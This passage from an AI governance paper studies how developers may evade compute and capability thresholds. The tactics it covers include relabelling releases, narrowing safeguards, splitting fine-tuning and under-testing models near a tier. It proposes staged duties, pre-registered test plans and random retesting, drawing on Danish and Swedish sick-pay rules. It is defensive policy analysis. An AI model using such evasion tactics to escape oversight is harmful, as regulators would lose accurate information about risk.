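| GPT-4.1 as "not frontier" | The closest fit to relabelling, but only to avoid a voluntary report | A definition of "frontier" that OpenAI was already using |
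| OpenAI drops persuasion | Possible substitution by changing the rule | Internal forecasts of a High score |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | A rule changed largely because of its cost, on the company's own account | Signs that Anthropic would have changed it without competitors |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | A self-serving reading of an unclear rule; breach not established | Earlier drafts of the rule, or a ruling in California |
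| OpenAI's July 2026 models | Unresolved | The severity of the flaws that the models exploited |
| Claude Opus 4 | Against substitution, although Anthropic had narrowed the tier's security standard | Evidence that it could not have met the old standard |
| ChatGPT agent | Against substitution | Missing safeguards in practice |
| Anthropic's August 2026 report | An understatement near the line, not shown to be avoidance | The redacted estimates |
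| Anthropic's November 2026 statement | Against substitution, on forecasts nobody outside can check | The forecasts themselves |
| Compute near 10^25 and 10^26 | No usable evidence either way | Verified compute totals for each model |

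## Designing thresholds that leave little to gain from switching category

Several of the developers above saved work through choices the rule left to them, such as how to label a release or how to read an ambiguous safeguard. The people who write thresholds can reduce what developers gain from such choices, but usually only by making the rule more complicated. Two attempts to redesign the waiting day show the same trade-off in a simpler setting.

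### Two redesigns of the waiting day

In October 1985, Glønborg of the Christian People's Party told the Danish parliament that the principle of the waiting day was right but its form could be better (Folketingstidende, 1985). He noted that employees bore the whole loss on the first day and nothing afterwards, and suggested that they might instead bear, say, 25 per cent of each day's loss for several days. Unions and employers could later negotiate the percentage and the number of days. Over four days at 25 per cent, the most anyone could lose would be one day's pay, as under the existing rule.

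The table shows how many days' pay an employee would lose, including under Sweden's current rule for someone who works five equal days a week.

| Length of spell | Full charge on the first day | 25% over four days | Sweden since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 days | 1 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| 10 days | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |

The two Danish columns assume full wages on all other days. Erik B. Smith objected in the same debate that sickness benefit hardly ever replaced full pay, so employees on benefit already lost a little every day.

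Under Glønborg's version, an employee who called a one-day illness a holiday would save only a quarter of a day's pay. The second, third and fourth days would each cost something, which answers the complaint about employees taking three days and paying for one. Employees would also have less reason to stay at home for fear of a second charge, because the first day of a new illness would cost much less.

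However, charging 25 per cent of pay over four days saves the employer less than a full first-day charge. In the earlier example of ten sick spells, it saves five days' pay instead of ten. A rate of 50 per cent would restore the full saving, but each ten-day spell would then cost the employee two days' pay. One-day spells would probably also become more common, because they would cost the employee less than a full day's pay.

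Sweden kept a fixed charge for each spell of sickness but changed how employers calculate it. Under the old rule, employees lost whatever they would have earned on the first day. The Swedish government's bill, *Karensavdrag* (2018), explained that this was hard on people with long shifts, and that others could avoid most of the charge by reporting sick late in the day. Employers now calculate sick pay at 80 per cent of wages from the start of the absence and deduct 20 per cent of an average week's sick pay. Most employees lose as much as before, according to Arbetsgivarverket (2018), the agency for government employers.

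Suppose someone on 8-hour days goes home ill an hour before the end of Monday's shift and stays at home on Tuesday. The old rule cost them 2.6 hours' pay, made up of one hour's pay for Monday and a fifth of Tuesday's. The new rule costs them 8.2 hours' pay, because most of the deduction comes out of Tuesday's sick pay. A nurse who works three 12-hour shifts a week now loses about 8 hours' pay for a missed shift, down from 12.

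The trade union confederation LO preferred to cap the deduction at eight hours. The government called this simple and clear but chose a more complicated rule, because under LO's proposal employees could still have avoided the deduction by reporting sick late. Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, opposed the bill, partly because people with irregular hours would find their deduction hard to predict. The government estimated that the agency's new computer systems would cost 64 million kronor.

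The new rule may also have given employers a reason to replace long shifts with shorter ones, because a first sick day on a long shift now costs them more. The association of municipalities and regions thought that some might do so.

### Smaller steps

An AI rule can also introduce its duties in stages. In the earlier calculation, a 2 million euro charge at a single threshold led a developer with spare computing power to cut back any run that would have been up to 22 per cent over the threshold.

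Suppose the rule charges half a million at each of four thresholds, spread over a tenfold range of compute. The developer then cuts back only if its plan is less than about 5 per cent above a threshold. On a logarithmic scale, the four small ranges where this happens are together as wide as the single large one, so just as many developers may hold back. But each gives up at most 5 per cent of its planned run instead of 18. If the charge rose smoothly by 2 million over the tenfold range, this developer would have no reason to stop anywhere within it.

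A regulator can easily increase fees or hours of testing in stages. Security is harder to divide because a partial security system may not stop any attackers. More stages also create more thresholds for developers to dispute or stay below.

Existing proposals use only a few steps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Two of these would license or monitor training above 10^25 operations and prohibit it above 10^27. Another would start monitoring at 10^22 and prohibit training above 10^24, with a separate limit of 10^23 on post-training. That limit would stop developers from moving large amounts of compute to post-training. But the upper step is a ban, so a developer close to it would have a much stronger reason to switch category than one close to the first step.

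### Reports from below the threshold

A short report from developers below the threshold would make non-reporting harder and show whether models were clustering just below it. The EU already has part of such a system. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must document the model's training compute and give the record to the EU's AI Office on request.

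However, developers that release a model under a free and open licence can be exempt from this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer could therefore train an open model with 9 × 10^24 operations without keeping an official record of the total. Outsiders can examine the model, but they may not know how much data it was trained on. Requiring the compute figure from all developers would close this gap with little extra work.

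The duties at the lower threshold have to be light. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for harmful uses of small models with that needed for ordinary research and business. It concluded that thresholds low enough to block the harmful uses would significantly disrupt the legitimate ones. A single academic experiment can use enough compute to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

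### Adding up related training

Developers can also stay below a threshold by splitting up the work. Suppose a company makes three modifications, each using 5 × 10^24 operations, to a model that somebody else trained with 3 × 10^25. The EU's limit, one third of the original training compute, is then 10^25. No single modification reaches it, but together they use 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator will catch this only if it adds the modifications together.

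Pistillo and Villalobos proposed in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the United States count fine-tuning towards a model's total compute once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. A developer could stop each round of fine-tuning at 14 per cent, so this limit also has to apply to the total across rounds. Even a limit on the total would miss some important changes, because fine-tuning with less than 1 per cent of the original compute can greatly improve a model at particular tasks.

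California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed amount. Fine-tuning a regulated model would have created a new regulated model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. One advantage of a fixed amount over a percentage is that a company can't raise its allowance by starting from a larger model.

Adding up modifications requires each company to keep records of a model's ancestry, including work that others did, and a small firm using an open model may have no way to find this out. The obvious new way to switch category is to divide the modifications among several companies. Counting affiliates together helps, but it doesn't cover independent firms that build on each other's work.

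Pistillo and Villalobos also wanted regulators to count the computing power a model uses to produce answers. They estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed imposes duties based on this use. It would be hard to count, because the same model can give short answers to one customer and very long ones to another. Testing the model with ample computing power for its answers deals with the problem more directly.

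### Several criteria

A developer gains little by staying below one threshold if meeting any other criterion still brings it under the rule. When a rule applies only to developers that meet every criterion, each added criterion gives them another way to avoid it. For example, a developer can avoid California's heavier tier by staying below either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold.

The EU comes closer to the first arrangement, since the Commission can designate a model that used little training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists having at least 10,000 registered business users as one of the Commission's criteria. A developer might respond by selling through a few large resellers to keep that number down. The Commission's discretion also makes it harder for developers to predict their duties.

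An early draft of SB 1047 also covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so better training methods would not have taken a model out of the rule. But the rule would have covered more and more models as training became cheaper, and the final version dropped the clause. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that researchers still disagree about whether thresholds should use compute at all, and suggests studying thresholds based on both compute and test results.

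### Settling the test in advance

Anthropic narrowed a security standard about a week before releasing the first model to need it, and OpenAI clarified an ambiguous safeguard in the system card of the model in dispute. Both changes would look less suspicious if the companies had made them before they knew the results. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance for a similar reason.

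A developer could file a test plan with a regulator before testing begins. The plan would specify the risk category for each test, the token budget, the number of attempts and the score that triggers the next tier. The developer could still correct mistakes, but any change that loosened the plan would apply only to its next model. Most of the company policies that METR surveyed already specify when or how often to test, but a schedule doesn't determine which score triggers the next tier.

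Advance plans make it difficult to move a bad result into another category or to choose the token budget afterwards. In the earlier example, that budget decided a model's tier. A company could still write a small budget into its plan, so the regulator has to set a minimum. The company might also try several tests privately and register those on which its model does badly. Keeping a log of every test, including trial runs, would make this riskier. The main drawback of advance plans is that they are rigid, and testers often find a better method halfway through.

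**Unclear test results could count as crossing the threshold.** Developers would then lose most of the benefit of a half-hearted test. Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated individual models this way, and a binding rule would require it every time. Under such a rule, developers would have to apply expensive safeguards to some harmless models.

Developers would also have a new reason to look for tests that produce a clear "no", including tests so narrow or awkward that even a dangerous model would fail. A regulator could require each developer to run the same test on a model that outsiders already know to have the dangerous ability. If that model also fails, the test can't show that the new model lacks the ability.

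### Outside checks and early reports

Regulators in the EU, the United States and the UK have relied on compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of these regulators has an independent technical way to check the figures or to discover undeclared training runs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that such rules can fail when companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. It cites an earlier AI rule in New York, which led to widespread "null compliance".

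Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act also limits what a developer can gain by contesting its classification. If the developer loses, its duties run from the moment the model met the threshold, not from the date of the decision.

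An outside audit can expose a false compute total or a weak capability test. But auditors need rare skills, access to trade secrets and time before a release. Developers that choose and pay their own auditors can look for lenient ones, so the regulator should assign the auditors. Outside approval can also keep a category small, as it probably did with Denmark's exemption for chronic illness, but it may shut out people with a good claim.

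A developer that discovers its own mistake also needs a reason to admit it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends combining incident reports with safe harbours, which protect those who report, and cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. Similarly, in the first year of the EU's rules, the AI Office treated developers that had signed its code of practice as acting in good faith even if they didn't carry out every commitment immediately.

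Such protection can itself give companies a reason to switch category. A company that expects an inspection could report first to escape a fine, or hide one serious problem among hundreds of trivial reports. The protection should therefore cover a late or mistaken classification but not any resulting harm, and it should end when the regulator opens an inquiry.

### The case for a sharp line

Nearly all these remedies make a rule harder to apply. A compute threshold combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which the Commission considers reasonably easy for developers to estimate. They can estimate it before training starts, whereas test results come later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports compute thresholds for this reason and because they are objective. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also describes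 the burden as small, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

These are good reasons to use a sharp line to decide who sends a report or takes a first test, but weaker reasons to attach every expensive duty to the same line, especially when developers count their own compute and the EU accepts an error of 30 per cent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly recommends that compute thresholds, if used at all, serve as an easy-to-apply first filter.

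A harder objection is that the remedies may not be worth the effort. By the earlier calculation, the richest developers would stop short of the threshold only if their planned runs were within about 0.3 to 8 per cent of it, so refining the compute threshold would barely affect them and would matter mainly for smaller developers. Regulators should probably put more effort into capability tests, where a company can change tier without making its model weaker.

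Even a simple compute threshold needs revision. The compute used for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, so the threshold may need to rise to avoid covering too many models. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since developers can then reach the same capability with less compute. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a full new law, but it would have to give developers notice because they plan large training runs months ahead.

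### A redesign of the EU threshold

The redesign below keeps the threshold at 10^25 operations but makes less of the cost depend on crossing it. It splits the same illustrative charge of 2 million euros into three parts.

| Trigger | Duty | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 × 10^24 operations | Report of total compute, earlier models used and usual tokens per answer | €0.1 million |
| More than 10^25 operations, or public test scores as high as those of models above that line | Incident reports, and a capability test under a plan lodged in advance | €0.4 million |
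| A dangerous capability that the test finds or cannot rule out | Full risk reduction and security | €1.5 million |

The total would include all modifications by the same company and its affiliates over two years. The Commission would assign the tester and set the minimum token budget. A developer that corrected its own figures before an inquiry would pay no fine for the error.

Suppose a developer with spare computing power plans a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Exceeding the threshold adds about 0.95 million euros to the value of its model. The single charge of 2 million is more than that gain, so the developer stops at the threshold, but under the redesign it pays only 0.4 million and trains the larger model. Developers that expect to pass the test now stop only if they would exceed the threshold by up to 4 per cent, compared with 22 per cent under the single charge. If they pay for each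 operation, that limit falls from 103 per cent to about 35 per cent.

A developer that sees an even chance of failing the test expects to pay 1.15 million, so its range is about 12 per cent. The second trigger is meant to deal with this. The reasoning model described earlier used a total of 9.6 × 10^24 operations but performed like one trained with far more. It would have to take the test because of its scores, so its developer would save nothing by staying below 10^25.

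The first row would bring in a moderate number of models. The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be above it. Just over 30 models were above 10^25 in mid-2025. If the rest were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 45 to 80 would fall between 3 × 10^24 and 10^25. The true figure was probably lower because smaller models are more common, but it will have grown since.

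The redesign has a serious weakness. It bases the heaviest requirements on the test result instead of the size of the training run, which gives developers more reason to want a low score. It also drops some current requirements for large models that pass. If such a model has a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for, it would have fewer safeguards than it does today.

### A monitoring plan

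Denmark's government did not order a study of the waiting day's effects until 1985, more than two years after the rule began. Sweden's bill suggested a first follow-up some years after the 2019 change, even though the government had no overview of how many people worked long shifts.

The EU can no longer collect a baseline unaffected by the duties for its present threshold, because they already apply. The rules around the threshold are also still changing. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Act will take full effect only in 2028. The next opportunity to collect a baseline is before a change to the threshold itself. The Commission could start collecting the figures below at least a year before the change, and preferably before announcing it.

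| Category | Figures to collect | Possible sign of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 operations | Planned and final compute | Runs end below plan mainly near the line |
| Models just below 10^25 | Compute and test scores | More models, with scores like those above the line |
| Longer answers | Tokens per answer | A rise mainly among models just below the line |
| Modified models | Compute and original model | Many modifications just under one-third |
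| Internal models | Number, uses and time before release | Longer internal use after release duties increase |
| Capability tests | Token budget, attempts and staff hours | Less effort when scores approach a threshold |
| Incidents | Number and severity in each tier | Fewer reports, but no fall in incidents that outsiders discover |

With so few models, counting those above and below the threshold will rarely show whether developers are avoiding it, so comparing each run with its own plan is more informative. If a developer books chips for 1.2 × 10^25 operations and stops at 9.9 × 10^24, the regulator can ask why. The developer's order with the cloud company provides a second record of the plan, much as payroll data provided a second record for French firms. The regulator should make the same comparison around 2 × 10^25, where no new duties begin. If runs fall short of their plans just as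 often there, broken chips or tight budgets are a likelier explanation than the rule.

For capability tests, the regulator could choose models at random, much as Sweden's certificate experiment relied on birth dates. Each year, the Commission could draw a third of all reported models by lot and have outsiders retest them with a larger budget. If the retest raises scores much more for models just below a capability threshold than for models just above it, developers have probably tested less thoroughly when a high score would have put a model over the threshold. Because the draw would include models at every level, a developer could not lower its chance of a retest by reporting a lower score.
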